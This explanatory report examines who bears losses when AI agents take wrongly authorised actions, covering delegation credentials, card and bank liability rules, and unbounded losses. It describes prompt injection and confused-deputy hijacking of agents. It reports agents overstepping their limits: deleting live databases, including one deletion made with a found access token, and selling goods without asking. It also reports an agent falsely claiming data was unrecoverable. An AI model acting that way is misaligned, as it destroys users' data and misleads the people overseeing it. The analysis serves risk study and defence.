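# Bounding the losses from wrongful authorisations of actions by AI agents

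## What it is to authorise an agent's action, and how that goes wrong

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, accounts or payment credentials, whereas a chatbot only writes replies. People use agents to book flights, pay invoices, answer email and sell second-hand goods, and companies let them move money and change or delete data. An agent takes each of these actions on somebody's authority. A bank sends a payment, or a server erases a file, because its software treats the request as authorised by the account holder. A *wrongful authorisation* is an action that a system accepts as authorised although the person whose authority it relies on did not intend it, or agreed to it only because of deception or error.

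The loss that a wrongly authorised action can cause depends on the rules around it. The loss from a fraudulent card payment has a known limit, and established rules determine who pays. An agent that signs a contract, sends out a confidential file or wipes a database may cause a loss with no known limit and no established rules for who pays. A *loss bound* is the maximum possible loss, stated in advance with its assumptions. Finding one for an agent's actions starts with establishing who authorised what and how anyone else can tell.

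### The parties, and the path from intention to action

Much of the vocabulary comes from the law of agency, which governs one person acting on behalf of another. The *principal* is the person or organisation for whom the agent acts and whose authority it uses. The *counterparty* is whoever the agent deals with, such as a merchant, a bank or another agent. The *agent provider* is the company that builds or runs the agent, and its interests may differ from the principal's. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the provider has a deal with that seller. The price is within the limit, and the user may never learn of the cheaper offer.

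A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. A human agent is also liable for overspending. If the principal allowed $100 for a delivery and the agent spent $150 without authority, the agent owes the extra $50. As Riedl and Desai point out, such penalties do not apply to software. With an AI agent, the principal, the provider or the counterparty has to bear the $50, and this causes much of the difficulty in bounding losses.

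Even between humans, instructions are never complete. Someone who asks an assistant to send a document by overnight mail seldom names the carrier. Under agency law, the assistant has implied authority to do whatever they reasonably understand the task to need. An AI agent has the same latitude, but there is no comparable body of practice for judging what is reasonable.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem*, trace how authority passes from a principal's intention to an agent's action. The intention consists of a task and a boundary around what the agent may do to complete it. The agent cannot observe either. It receives only the *mandate*, the task and limits that the principal gives it in advance, usually in ordinary language with a few settings attached. The agent interprets the task and boundary from the mandate and fills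 any gaps with assumptions. While it acts, it takes in search results, web pages, stored notes and messages from other agents. It may also hand part of the work to another agent, which has to form its own interpretation from whatever it receives. Only the final result, such as a ticket, a payment or a deleted folder, is definite enough to compare with the original intention.

Google uses "mandate" more narrowly in its Agent Payments Protocol. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a mandate there as a user's signed authorisation, cryptographically tied to the contents of a transaction. The broader sense is more useful here because most of what principals tell their agents is unsigned.

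### Authentication, authorisation and approval

Three things should happen before an agent's action takes effect, and people don't usually distinguish them in everyday speech. *Authentication* establishes who is asking. *Authorisation* determines what that party may do. An *approval* is a decision, by a person or an automated approver, to let one particular action go ahead. For example, a company might have an agent that pays suppliers. The bank authenticates the agent by recognising its credential. The company's policy authorises the agent to pay registered suppliers. A finance manager then looks at one invoice and approves the payment.

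Each step can succeed while the next one fails. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, notes that an agent may hold a valid token (the digital pass it presents to a service) and still lack the authority for a specific request. It adds that a language model's choice to use a tool is a proposal, and that another component has to decide whether to permit it.

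*Bounded Agents* (2026) separates the classical question of whether a principal has permission for an action from the question of whether the action is related to the declared task. If an agent with permission to pay invoices from the company's bank account is given the task of booking a train, a payment to a supplier would be permitted but unrelated to the task.

Standards bodies are still working on how to express any of this for agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked industry how an agent might prove its authority for a specific action, and how it might convey the intent behind an action, in a February 2026 draft titled *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

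### What a delegation credential proves

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, January 2025) sets out the best-known proposal for making an agent's authority checkable, called *authenticated delegation*. It is meant to let a counterparty verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the user has granted the permissions the action needs. The design extends two widely used web standards: OAuth 2.0, which lets a user give one service access to data held at another, and OpenID Connect, which adds a login.

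The user first logs in with an identity provider and registers the agent there. The user then issues a delegation. Three tokens carry the result:

- The user ID token identifies the human, and is the same kind of token that ordinary logins produce.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent, and can describe its capabilities and limitations.
- The delegation token authorises that agent to act for that user. It refers to the other two tokens, for example through a cryptographic fingerprint of each, and carries the user's digital signature. It should also specify when it expires or how to revoke it, and it can state the scope of what the user delegated.

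The hard part of authorising an agent is setting the scope of what it may do. South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources (which folders, accounts or websites the agent may touch) from limits on tasks (what it may do there). Conventional software can enforce a list of folders, but enforcing "draft the financial report" takes judgement. They therefore propose that a language model translate the user's plain-language wishes into formal rules on resources, which the user then reviews. They concede that reviewers may miss subtle errors in the translation, and that this is more likely the longer the rules are.

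If all of this works, the counterparty knows that a particular key signed a delegation to a particular agent within stated limits, and that the delegation is still valid. That would already improve on common practice. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata, which Surapani and colleagues cite, only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems.

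The credential does not prove that the human wanted the action. Surapani and colleagues point out that cryptography can reliably prove that the holder of a key made a signature, but not that a person understood and intended a specific effect. The person approves a goal, and a model turns it into specific tool calls through probabilistic reasoning. There is no cryptographic record of that step, so a stronger signature at the start does not help. *AI Identity* (2026) gives the extreme case, in which an attacker has taken over an agent's reasoning and the agent copies sensitive records out of a database. The system can still generate a mathematically valid proof that the agent was authorised to open that database.

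Software can predict whether a purchase will stay under budget and check afterwards whether it did. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) argue that no such check can establish whether the purchase was what the user wanted, because the evidence would be a state of mind. They therefore object to the name of Verifiable Intent, a standard that Mastercard and Google released in early 2026. They consider its engineering sound, because it sets binding limits on the amount, merchant and time window, and includes the user's open-ended instructions without presenting them as enforceable. But they expect auditors and users to read the name as a promise that covers the instructions too.

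Bhatia and Neuman seem right, at least about a payment system that has a second or two to decide, which can check the limits but only estimate the intention behind them. The strongest version of their claim is open to dispute, since people do say what they meant and courts routinely infer intention from evidence. Bhatia and Neuman would reply that feedback after the event changes with the outcome, so that a traveller who liked the seat forgives the surcharge.

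The law can also hold a principal to an action they did not intend. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, which South and colleagues discuss, a principal can be responsible for acts that a reasonable outsider takes to be authorised. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* notes that US rules on electronic transfers can treat an agent's payment as authorised even when it falls outside what the consumer intended. A wrongful authorisation in the sense used here can therefore be lawful, leaving the loss with whoever first bore it.

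### Four kinds of wrongful authorisation

It helps to sort the cases by where the error enters.

An *impostor* may give the order. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* describes someone who breaks into a shopper's Amazon account, or clones the shopper's phone, and orders goods through the shopping assistant. The assistant follows its instructions correctly, but they come from the wrong person. Sharing passwords makes impostors harder to detect. People commonly give agents their own login details, according to *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post on agent identity, and a service may then have trouble telling the agent from the human.

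The agent may *exceed or misread its mandate*. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. Nobody had stolen anything, and the user did want groceries. They suggest that an agent buying eggs just after an outbreak of bird flu would have to choose between paying an inflated price and not buying a staple. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had 44 incidents in its database by May 2026 in which agents clearly acted against their users' intent, according to Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans*. That count covers only known cases and can't be converted into a rate, since nobody knows how many agent actions went as intended.

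The principal may be *deceived* into approving the action. NIST describes attackers who already have a victim's password and send repeated login requests to the victim's phone until the victim approves one. The approval is real and comes from the right person. An attacker who can influence the content or frequency of an agent's permission requests can exploit them in the same way.

The principal may also approve an action by *honest mistake*, with no attacker involved. In September 2026 the technology reviewer Matt Robb let Muse, Meta's agent, handle his Facebook Marketplace listing for a keyboard. Daily Pakistan's *AI Agents 'Out of Control' as Meta AI Muse sells Item* relays Robb's account that Muse agreed a price with a buyer, gave out his home address and arranged a time for collection, all without asking him. The buyer waited outside the building for about 20 minutes, left without the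 keyboard and posted a bad review. Mint reports that Robb later realised he had set the permission to "Always", believing that Muse would still check with him about offers. Meta said that Muse had not breached its privacy controls and that the company would make the permission prompt clearer.

The Muse case shows how much the label can depend on who applies it. Robb could say that the agent exceeded what he meant to allow, while Meta could say that he allowed it. Both descriptions fit the facts, but they imply that different parties should pay.

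### When someone else's words steer the agent

An agent can exceed its mandate because of *prompt injection*, in which content that the agent reads contains hidden instructions and the agent treats them as its principal's. A language model receives its task and the content it reads as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish an instruction with authority from a sentence in an email that looks like one. It may then follow the embedded instructions "as if the user had given them" (*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, 2026). *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) calls this the indirect form, as distinct from adversarial text typed straight into the model's input, and notes that it can change which tool an agent picks, what values it fills in and how it interprets the results. A *hijacked agent* is one that follows an attacker's instructions while it holds its principal's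 authority.

Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, a read-only task. One message contains a request for payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, but does not pass on the read-only restriction. The finance agent has a valid credential and makes the payment. The service that receives its instruction authenticates it correctly, but has no means of detecting that a stranger's email prompted the payment. Computer scientists call this a *confused deputy*, a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its legitimate powers. Surapani and colleagues observe that the damage scales with the authority the agent holds at that moment, and hardly at all with the cleverness of the text.

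This differs from impersonation because the credential stays with its rightful holder, although in both cases the attacker's words are taken for the principal's. Better identity checks on the principal would therefore stop the thief with the cloned phone but not the attack through the invoice.

### The authorisation-execution gap

Wu and colleagues propose a single measure for much of this, the *authorisation-execution gap*, which is the difference between what a principal intends to authorise and what the agent executes. They trace the gap to three sources, each at a different stage between intention and action.

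The principal may give an incomplete mandate, leaving exceptions or stopping rules unstated. The channels through which the agent receives information during the task may be corrupted, so that outside content redirects it, as in prompt injection. Authority may also fragment as work passes between agents, each of which sees only some of the limits.

Their worked example is a flight booking. Alice tells an AI travel agent to book an economy seat from New York to Boston tomorrow morning for under $250. One agent plans the trip, keeps to the morning and forwards an 8:00 itinerary. A second ranks the tickets, keeps to economy class and picks one with a listed fare of $235. A booking service then adds $28 in taxes and seat fees. It checks that the seat is available and that the payment completes, but it never receives Alice's budget. The final charge is $263, which is $13 over the limit. Each step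 passed its own check, but none compared the total with Alice's limit.

Wu and colleagues present the $13 gap as fragmentation, but it could instead come from the mandate, because, as they note, "under $250" leaves open whether Alice meant the listed fare or the final charge. If she meant the fare, there is no gap and the agents did as she asked. The two diagnoses need different fixes, and the receipt doesn't show which is right. Corruption could also affect this booking. If the airline's site showed a banner recommending business class for $40 more, and the ranking agent mistook the banner for Alice's preference, she would end up in a cabin she never asked for.

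This position paper sorts failures that other researchers have documented, but does not measure how often each source causes them. Its assumptions also leave out much of the subject. It takes the principal to be benign, and supposes that nobody has tampered with the authorisation system's stored rules or the software that checks them. It sets aside incompetence, where the mandate is clear but the agent plans badly or picks the wrong tool, although the principal loses just as much. It also handles deception of the principal poorly. Its definitions give authority to whatever the principal explicitly endorses, so an approval that a fraudster has coaxed out of Alice could show little or no gap and still empty her account.

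Alice's ticket also illustrates the terms used to describe the defences. Suppose she has to approve the purchase, and approves $235. *Effect binding* is a technical link that makes an approval valid only for the exact action the approver saw, so a charge of $263 would need a new one. Her approval is only as reliable as the description she sees, so it matters whether she has a *trusted display*, a description of the pending action that comes from software the agent cannot alter. A cap of $250 on each booking would still let an agent make ten bookings at $240. An *aggregate limit* caps the total value or number of actions over a period. A *rollback* reverses an action that has already taken effect, as when the airline voids the ticket after the sale. The *residual loss* is what remains after prevention, limits and reversal, such as a cancellation fee, and Alice, the agent provider, the airline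 or the bank must bear it.

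## How card payments cap a fraud loss, and where the cap ends

A stolen credit card is the standard example of a fraud with a known limit. In the United States, the best-known figure is $50, the most that the law lets a bank charge the cardholder, but this does not limit how much the thief can take. The way banks process card payments sets a separate limit on the theft, and the two limits hold under different assumptions.

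### From the stolen card to the chargeback

Suppose a thief buys a $3,000 laptop with a stolen credit card. The shop sends the card details to its own bank, the *acquirer*. The acquirer passes them through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard to the *issuer*, the bank that gave the cardholder the card. The issuer's software has a second or two to respond. It checks that the card is valid, that nobody has reported it missing, and that the price is within the cardholder's remaining credit. If the cardholder has a limit of $5,000 and already owes $1,200, the issuer declines anything above $3,800. Card companies call a positive response an "authorisation", but it is closer to an approval in the sense used here, because it lets one particular payment go ahead.

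The issuer also screens the payment for signs of fraud. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) notes that many screening systems raise an alert when a burst of payment requests arrives, because bursts usually mean that someone has broken into the account. An AI agent booking a holiday can legitimately produce the same pattern in seconds. The law firm suggests that banks add other data to the screening, such as the agent's identity token or the user's original instruction. Without such data, a bank would have to either block some legitimate agents or relax a check that catches thieves. Screening makes fraud less frequent but doesn't cap the loss, because a payment that looks normal goes through.

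When the cardholder notices the laptop on a statement and disputes the charge, the loss usually passes from party to party in the order that Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* describes. The issuer refunds the cardholder first and generally bears the cost for the time being. It can then recover the money from the acquirer through a *chargeback*, and the acquirer recovers it from the merchant. The merchant can defeat the chargeback with sufficient evidence that the payment was properly authorised and authenticated.

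### How a $3,000 fraud is divided

*Regulation Z* limits how much a cardholder owes after credit card fraud. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, publishes the relevant section, *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, with official comments. The cardholder owes at most $50 or the value the thief obtained before the cardholder notified the issuer, whichever is less. This limit applies once to a whole series of fraudulent purchases, and the cardholder owes nothing for those made after the notice. Before collecting any of the $50, the issuer must conduct a reasonable investigation, for instance by checking where the goods went. It cannot automatically reject a claim just because the cardholder refuses to file a police report.

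If the thief orders online with nothing but the card number and the details printed beside it, the cardholder owes nothing at all, because the issuer has no means of identifying who used the card. The card networks also have *zero-liability* policies, under which cardholders generally pay nothing for unauthorised purchases, subject to certain conditions. The $3,000 can therefore fall in several places:

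| What happened | Cardholder | Issuer | Merchant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uses the card in a shop, and the merchant can prove proper authentication | $50 | $2,950 | $0 |
| The same, with a zero-liability policy | $0 | $3,000 | $0 |
| A thief orders online with the card number, and the merchant has no such proof | $0 | $0 | $3,000 |
| Someone to whom the cardholder lent the card buys the laptop without permission | $3,000 | $0 | $0 |

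Each row adds up to $3,000 because the cap on the cardholder's share moves the rest of the loss to somebody else without reducing the total. In the third row, the merchant has also lost the laptop.

The $3,800 of available credit caps the total loss. This cap holds only if the issuer checks every purchase against the limit before the merchant hands over the goods, and if the cardholder does not pay off the balance in the meantime, which would free more credit for the thief. Each card has its own cap, so someone who stores five cards with a shopping agent exposes the unused credit on all five.

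### Debit cards and the cost of reporting late

Debit cards and electronic transfers take money directly from a bank account, and *Regulation E* applies to them. Here the customer's share depends on how quickly they report the problem. The limits appear in eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, the US government's online edition of the rule:

- A customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning about it owes at most $50.
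- A customer who takes longer owes at most $500.
- A customer who fails to report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it can also owe the full amount of any later transfers, up to the time of the report. The bank must show that a report within the 60 days would have prevented them.

Benton, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, works through a case in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (2025). A customer learns on 1 January that a thief has her debit card, but doesn't tell the bank. The thief spends $100 on 2 January and $600 on 6 January. The bank sends a statement showing both payments on 30 January. On 10 April the thief spends another $400, and the customer calls the bank the next day. She is liable for $50 of the first payment, $450 of the second and all of the third, a total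 of $900 out of $1,100. If the April payment had been $4,000, she would have been liable for $4,500. Once 60 days have passed since the statement, she can lose everything in the account and any overdraft until she calls the bank.

The first two tiers apply only when the fraud involves an *access device*, meaning a card, code or other means of getting into the account. For an unauthorised transfer made without one, the customer owes nothing until the 60 days have passed, and after that can owe the full amount.

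Carelessness does not raise the customer's share of the loss. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, the same limits apply even to a customer who wrote the PIN on the card. The customer's share depends on how promptly they report, which is a problem for delegation because people who leave their bills to an agent will probably read their statements less often. A loss that would have stopped at $50 or $500 could then grow for months.

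The networks' zero-liability policies can remove the customer's share of the loss for debit cards too. Benton explains that if the customer's account agreement incorporates the network's limit, the bank cannot charge the customer more. But these policies are voluntary, have exclusions and, like the law, cover only unauthorised payments.

### When a payment counts as authorised

Regulation Z defines unauthorised use as use by someone who is not the cardholder and has no "actual, implied, or apparent authority", and from which the cardholder receives no benefit. Actual authority is the permission the cardholder gave, while implied and apparent authority have their usual meanings in agency law. Whether someone has any of these kinds of authority usually depends on state law.

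This explains the last row of the table. Suppose a cardholder lends the card to a colleague to buy lunch, and the colleague buys the laptop. Under the official comments, cardholders are liable when someone they gave the card to exceeds the authority given, unless they had already told the issuer that this person could no longer use it. Regulation E leads to the same result. Its definition of an unauthorised transfer, in the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, refers only to actual authority, but excludes transfers by anyone the customer gave the card or code to. Under the regulation's comments, such a customer is "fully liable".

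An AI agent with its user's card details closely resembles the colleague. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, by the law firm Goodwin, calls the question of liability between users and banks "largely settled". It says that a user who gives credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for what follows, unless the user told the bank that the permission had ended or the bank broke its own security procedures. For credit cards, it says slightly more tentatively that apparent authority "arguably covers" an agent that exceeds its actual authority. *New Reg E Liability* (Lande, 2026) warns of the opposite outcome, in which AI tools "dramatically increase bank liability" under Regulation E. As the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out, courts have yet to apply the common law of agency to autonomous AI systems, so neither view has been tested.

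Both the customer and the bank can find support in the wording of Regulation E. It defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. A customer could argue that giving a password to an agent is not furnishing it to a person, so the exclusion does not apply. However, an unauthorised transfer must also come from a person other than the customer. If the agent is not a person, the bank can reply that the customer made the transfer using a tool, or that the agent provider, which is an organisation, made it with credentials the customer supplied. If either reply succeeds, the customer bears the loss.

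Goodwin's reading therefore seems the stronger one when an agent overspends or misreads its mandate. The user then also tends to get the goods, so they will struggle to show that they received no benefit.

A hijacked agent is a harder case for the banks. The customer gave credentials to the agent, but not to the attacker whose hidden text caused the payment. Under both regulations, a payment is unauthorised if a criminal obtained the card or code from the customer by fraud. The comment in Regulation Z also covers a person who "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud. A credit cardholder could argue that this describes prompt injection, since the attacker started the payment without holding the card. Regulation E's comment lacks those words, so a debit customer would have to rely on the general definition and persuade a court that the attacker, not the agent, initiated the transfer.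 The user could therefore lose nothing if the agent paid by credit card, but the whole amount if it paid by debit card.

Credit cards offer a second route to a refund, because US law lets cardholders dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. Goodwin's lawyers expect some users to file such disputes simply because they dislike what an agent chose. The merchant bears the loss in practice, and a merchant with too many chargebacks risks penalties or losing its card processing. Davis Wright Tremaine expects merchants to respond by blocking agents with their existing fraud controls, unless the industry agrees on a way to prove what a user authorised.

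The user may also have a claim against the agent provider, though the law on such claims is unsettled. Goodwin's lawyers give the example of an agent that books a connecting flight which meets every stated preference but leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an obvious condition, while the provider could reply that the user never mentioned connection times. The result would depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records survive. Card networks have begun to write rules on those records, but complying with those rules does not prevent a customer from suing.

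### Business payments and wires

Much of this protection disappears when the principal is a company. If an issuer supplies ten or more credit cards for an organisation's employees, Regulation Z allows the issuer and the organisation to agree on any split of fraud losses, including one that leaves the organisation with all of them. An individual employee's liability is still limited to $50.

Regulation E covers consumers' accounts. Commercial payment orders and all wire transfers fall mainly under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that all 50 states and the District of Columbia have adopted in nearly identical form. According to Goodwin, a bank and its customer may agree in advance on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a code or a call to a named employee. If the bank then follows the procedure in good faith, the payment order generally binds the customer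 even if nobody authorised it.

An agent that pays a company's suppliers would typically hold whatever credentials the bank's security check requires. Suppose an email hijacks the agent, and it wires $300,000 to a stranger. The bank sends the money because the credentials are valid. Under the general rule, the company bears the $300,000 loss, and no statutory figure limits its share. The most it can lose is the account balance plus any credit the bank extends, or a lower limit if it arranged one beforehand. A consumer in the same position could at least argue about who initiated the transfer, but the company has much less room to do so because it agreed that passing the security check would be enough to authorise a payment.

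### When the victim makes the payment

In *authorised push payment* (APP) fraud, a deceived account holder makes the payment personally, whereas in the cases so far a thief or an agent made it. For example, a caller pretending to be from the bank persuades a customer to move savings to a "safe" account, or a fraudster sends a homebuyer false payment details. The victim logs in, passes every security check and sends the money. APP fraud is the closest existing parallel to a principal who approves an agent's action because of a lie. Regulation E's definition of an unauthorised transfer does not cover it, because that definition requires someone other than the consumer to initiate the transfer.

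Losses from authorised push payment (APP) fraud are comparable with those from unauthorised fraud. According to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), APP fraud cost victims in the United Kingdom £316 million in the first half of 2026, up 22% from a year earlier, while unauthorised fraud cost £343.5 million, down 2%.

Since 7 October 2024, the UK has required banks and other payment firms to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud. Under the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025), the victim's bank must ordinarily refund the money within five business days, and can then recover half from the bank that received it. The victim's bank may deduct an excess of up to £100, and the maximum refund is £85,000 per claim. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026) confirms that this maximum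 was still in force in June 2026.

A customer who loses £3,000 therefore gets at least £2,900 back. If the bank applies the full excess, the two banks pay £1,450 each. A customer who loses £100,000 bears at least £15,000 of the loss, unless the bank chooses to pay more. The regulator expected the £85,000 limit to cover 99.8% of cases in full but only 90% of the money lost, because a few very large frauds account for much of the total.

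A bank can refuse a claim if the customer took part in the fraud or acted with gross negligence, which means a "significant degree of carelessness". The bank has to prove this. It cannot refuse a claim for gross negligence, or deduct the excess, if the customer's vulnerability contributed to the fraud. The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year* reports that banks rejected only 3% of claims that year for lack of care.

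The rule protects individuals, charities and very small businesses, but not larger companies. It covers payments within the UK over Faster Payments and CHAPS. It excludes international transfers, money that a victim sends to their own account at a cryptocurrency exchange and then passes to a fraudster, and disputes with a genuine seller over missing or faulty goods. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reports Frontier's finding that firms' reimbursement rate is now 97% for claims within the rule, but only 65% for all claims.

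The same evaluation estimated that the policy had cut losses by £73 million a year, although industry figures show that APP losses rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. LBC's *APP fraud losses have fallen by an estimated £73m per year* explains that Frontier dated each fraud by the payment, while the industry body UK Finance used the date on which the bank closed the claim. UK Finance also counts frauds outside the rule. Victims of romance and investment scams may take months to realise what happened, so recent payments can look safer than they are. The size of the fall is therefore less certain than the rise in reimbursement. The regulator found no evidence for some critics' prediction that customers would become reckless.

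### If the agent is the one deceived

The UK rule applies where "the consumer has been deceived" into authorising a payment. Suppose a homeowner lets an agent pay household bills, and the agent pays a false £3,000 invoice from someone posing as the builder. The bank would owe a refund if the homeowner had read the invoice and paid it. But the homeowner knew nothing about it, so on a literal reading nobody deceived the consumer and the bank owes nothing under this rule.

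Coyle, in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing*, identifies this as a likely gap in liability. The payment may still be legally authorised even though the consumer exercised no judgement when it was made. Concepts such as deception and gross negligence also assume that a human made the decision. For example, the UK rule expects customers to heed a specific warning from their bank that a payment is probably a scam, but it is unclear whether a warning that only the agent received would count.

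The homeowner could instead argue that the payment was *unauthorised*, because the agent's permission covered genuine bills only. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations, a bank must refund an unauthorised payment unless it can show fraud or gross negligence by the customer, and the £85,000 limit does not apply. The bank would reply that the homeowner had consented. Coyle explains that customers normally consent by authenticating the payment with a PIN or fingerprint, even if an AI system chose the goods.

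When an agent pays bills, the customer may not authenticate each payment. Freshfields describes one workaround, in which the customer authenticates once and the agent then presents a time-limited token as proof. That token might show consent to paying the false invoice, or only to paying bills in general. The same question of scope arises in US law.

Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) argues against always putting the loss on the same party. People would have little reason to trust agents if users bore the risk of every payment that passed the technical checks, but useful services could become too expensive to offer if providers paid for every unexpected result. The law firm thinks who bears the loss should depend on the quality of the permissions and safeguards, and on how each party behaved. That seems fair, but it would replace a fixed cap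 with a case-by-case judgement, so users could not know their maximum loss in advance.

In the UK, HM Treasury asked in a July 2026 consultation, *Modernising payment services regulation*, whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability need to change for payments by agents, according to Ashfords. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a separate consultation on the reimbursement rule for December 2026 and a decision for May 2027. The planned topics include the standard of care for customers and the boundary with ordinary disputes, but not AI agents or the £85,000 limit.

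Freshfields suggests that, without specific guidance, regulators might extend the APP model to fraud involving agents. Users would have a known maximum recovery, and banks would share the cost equally. But the £85,000 limit applies to each claim, and there is no limit on the number of claims, so the banks' total loss would have no ceiling. One deceptive invoice format that works on a popular agent could produce thousands of claims within hours.

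## Why the loss from a wrongly approved agent action may have no ceiling

A request for a $3,000 payment includes the amount, which is the only figure a bank needs to enforce a limit. A request to delete a disk includes only the disk's identification number, and a request to send an email includes an address and some text. The software that receives such a request can check whether the agent has permission, but it has no amount to compare with a limit. Many other agent actions also lack an amount, so any ceiling on the loss has to come from outside the request.

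### The parts of a loss

It helps to break a loss into parts, because different things limit each one:

*loss = (value per action × number of actions before someone notices) + spread to other systems and people + consequential damage − recoveries*

A credit card's unused credit caps the total of all purchases made with it. An agent with access to files or a cloud account has no such cap. A single action can destroy or expose whatever the agent can reach, which may be one folder or everything a company has stored. If an agent can sign contracts, the limit is the largest contract a counterparty will accept, which the principal may have to honour under the doctrine of apparent authority.

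Without a shared total, the loss depends much more on how many actions the agent takes before someone notices. Card issuers screen for unusual bursts of payments, and cardholders see their statements. Email services usually restrict how many messages an account can send in a day to deter spam, and this also slows down a hijacked agent. Cloud services often limit the number of requests per minute, but this doesn't help if one request can do the damage.

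A thief with a stolen card number can only buy things, and the issuer can stop that by cancelling the card. An agent's access is often much wider than its task. Some agents operate a computer as a person would, by reading the screen and clicking. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025) points out that such an agent acts with all the privileges of the user's logged-in session, including access to payments and account settings. It adds that other systems cannot reliably tell the agent's actions from the user's, which makes the damage harder to trace.

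Damage can also spread between agents, when limits get lost in a handoff, and between tasks. Wu and colleagues describe an agent saving outside content in its notes and later treating it as an instruction, so that one bad web page affects tasks that begin weeks afterwards. Separating accounts and systems in advance limits both kinds of spread.

Consequential damage includes lost sales, missed deadlines, the cost of rebuilding and claims from other people. The card system does not cap this damage either. A chargeback returns what a thief spent, but it does not compensate a traveller who could not pay for a hotel because the thief had used up the credit. Such damage is small for most cardholders, but for a company that cannot operate without its database, it can easily exceed what the data cost to collect.

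Finally, the loss depends on how much the principal can recover. A chargeback can reverse a card payment, deleted data can be restored if a copy exists, and a court may set aside some contracts. But nobody can undo the disclosure of a confidential file to a competitor.

### Three deleted databases

The best-documented losses from agents so far are deletions, probably because the owners of the data were willing to write about them.

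In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. Fortune (2025) reported from his posts that the agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", when nobody was supposed to change anything. According to SaaStr's account, Lemkin's team had given eleven warnings in capital letters. After some database queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands that removed the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The team had not realised that the app used the same database for testing and live data.

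The agent then wrongly stated that recovery was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. The team recovered the data using a rollback feature that Replit already had, but SaaStr says the agent's false statement nearly prevented this. The freeze was part of the agent's mandate, but it existed only as text in the agent's instructions and did not limit what the agent could reach. SaaStr says that Replit's system had no means of enforcing a freeze at the time.

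In February 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost 2.5 years of students' homework, projects and scores from an online course platform, as he explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was setting up a different website with Claude Code (Anthropic's programming agent) and Terraform. Terraform creates and deletes cloud infrastructure by comparing what should exist with a stored record of what does exist. Grigorev had left that record on his old laptop, so Terraform treated the infrastructure as missing and began to build duplicates.

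Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old record across. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the current record with one describing the live course platform. The agent then said it would run Terraform's "destroy" command because this would be cleaner than deleting items one at a time. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let the agent go ahead. The command removed the database, the servers and every automatic backup he could see.

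Amazon, which hosted the platform, found a copy of the deleted data that did not appear in Grigorev's account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows. To get a faster response, he had upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. The agent had earlier advised him to keep the two websites' infrastructure separate, but he declined, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to the setup mistake on the new laptop. Grigorev blames himself for not reviewing the changes he let the agent plan and execute.

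On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the programming agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software rental businesses use to manage their operations. The deletion took nine seconds. The agent had been working on an unrelated task. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent found a Railway access token on the user's computer and used it to request the deletion of a storage volume. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered tokens with narrower access. Railway's system authenticated the request and carried it out at once. If a person had made the same deletion on Railway's website, it could have been undone within 48 hours.

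PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in a post copied on Readwise that Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so the deletion removed them too. The newest copy he could recover was three months old, and more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could get the rest back. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but the deletion is consistent with that guess.

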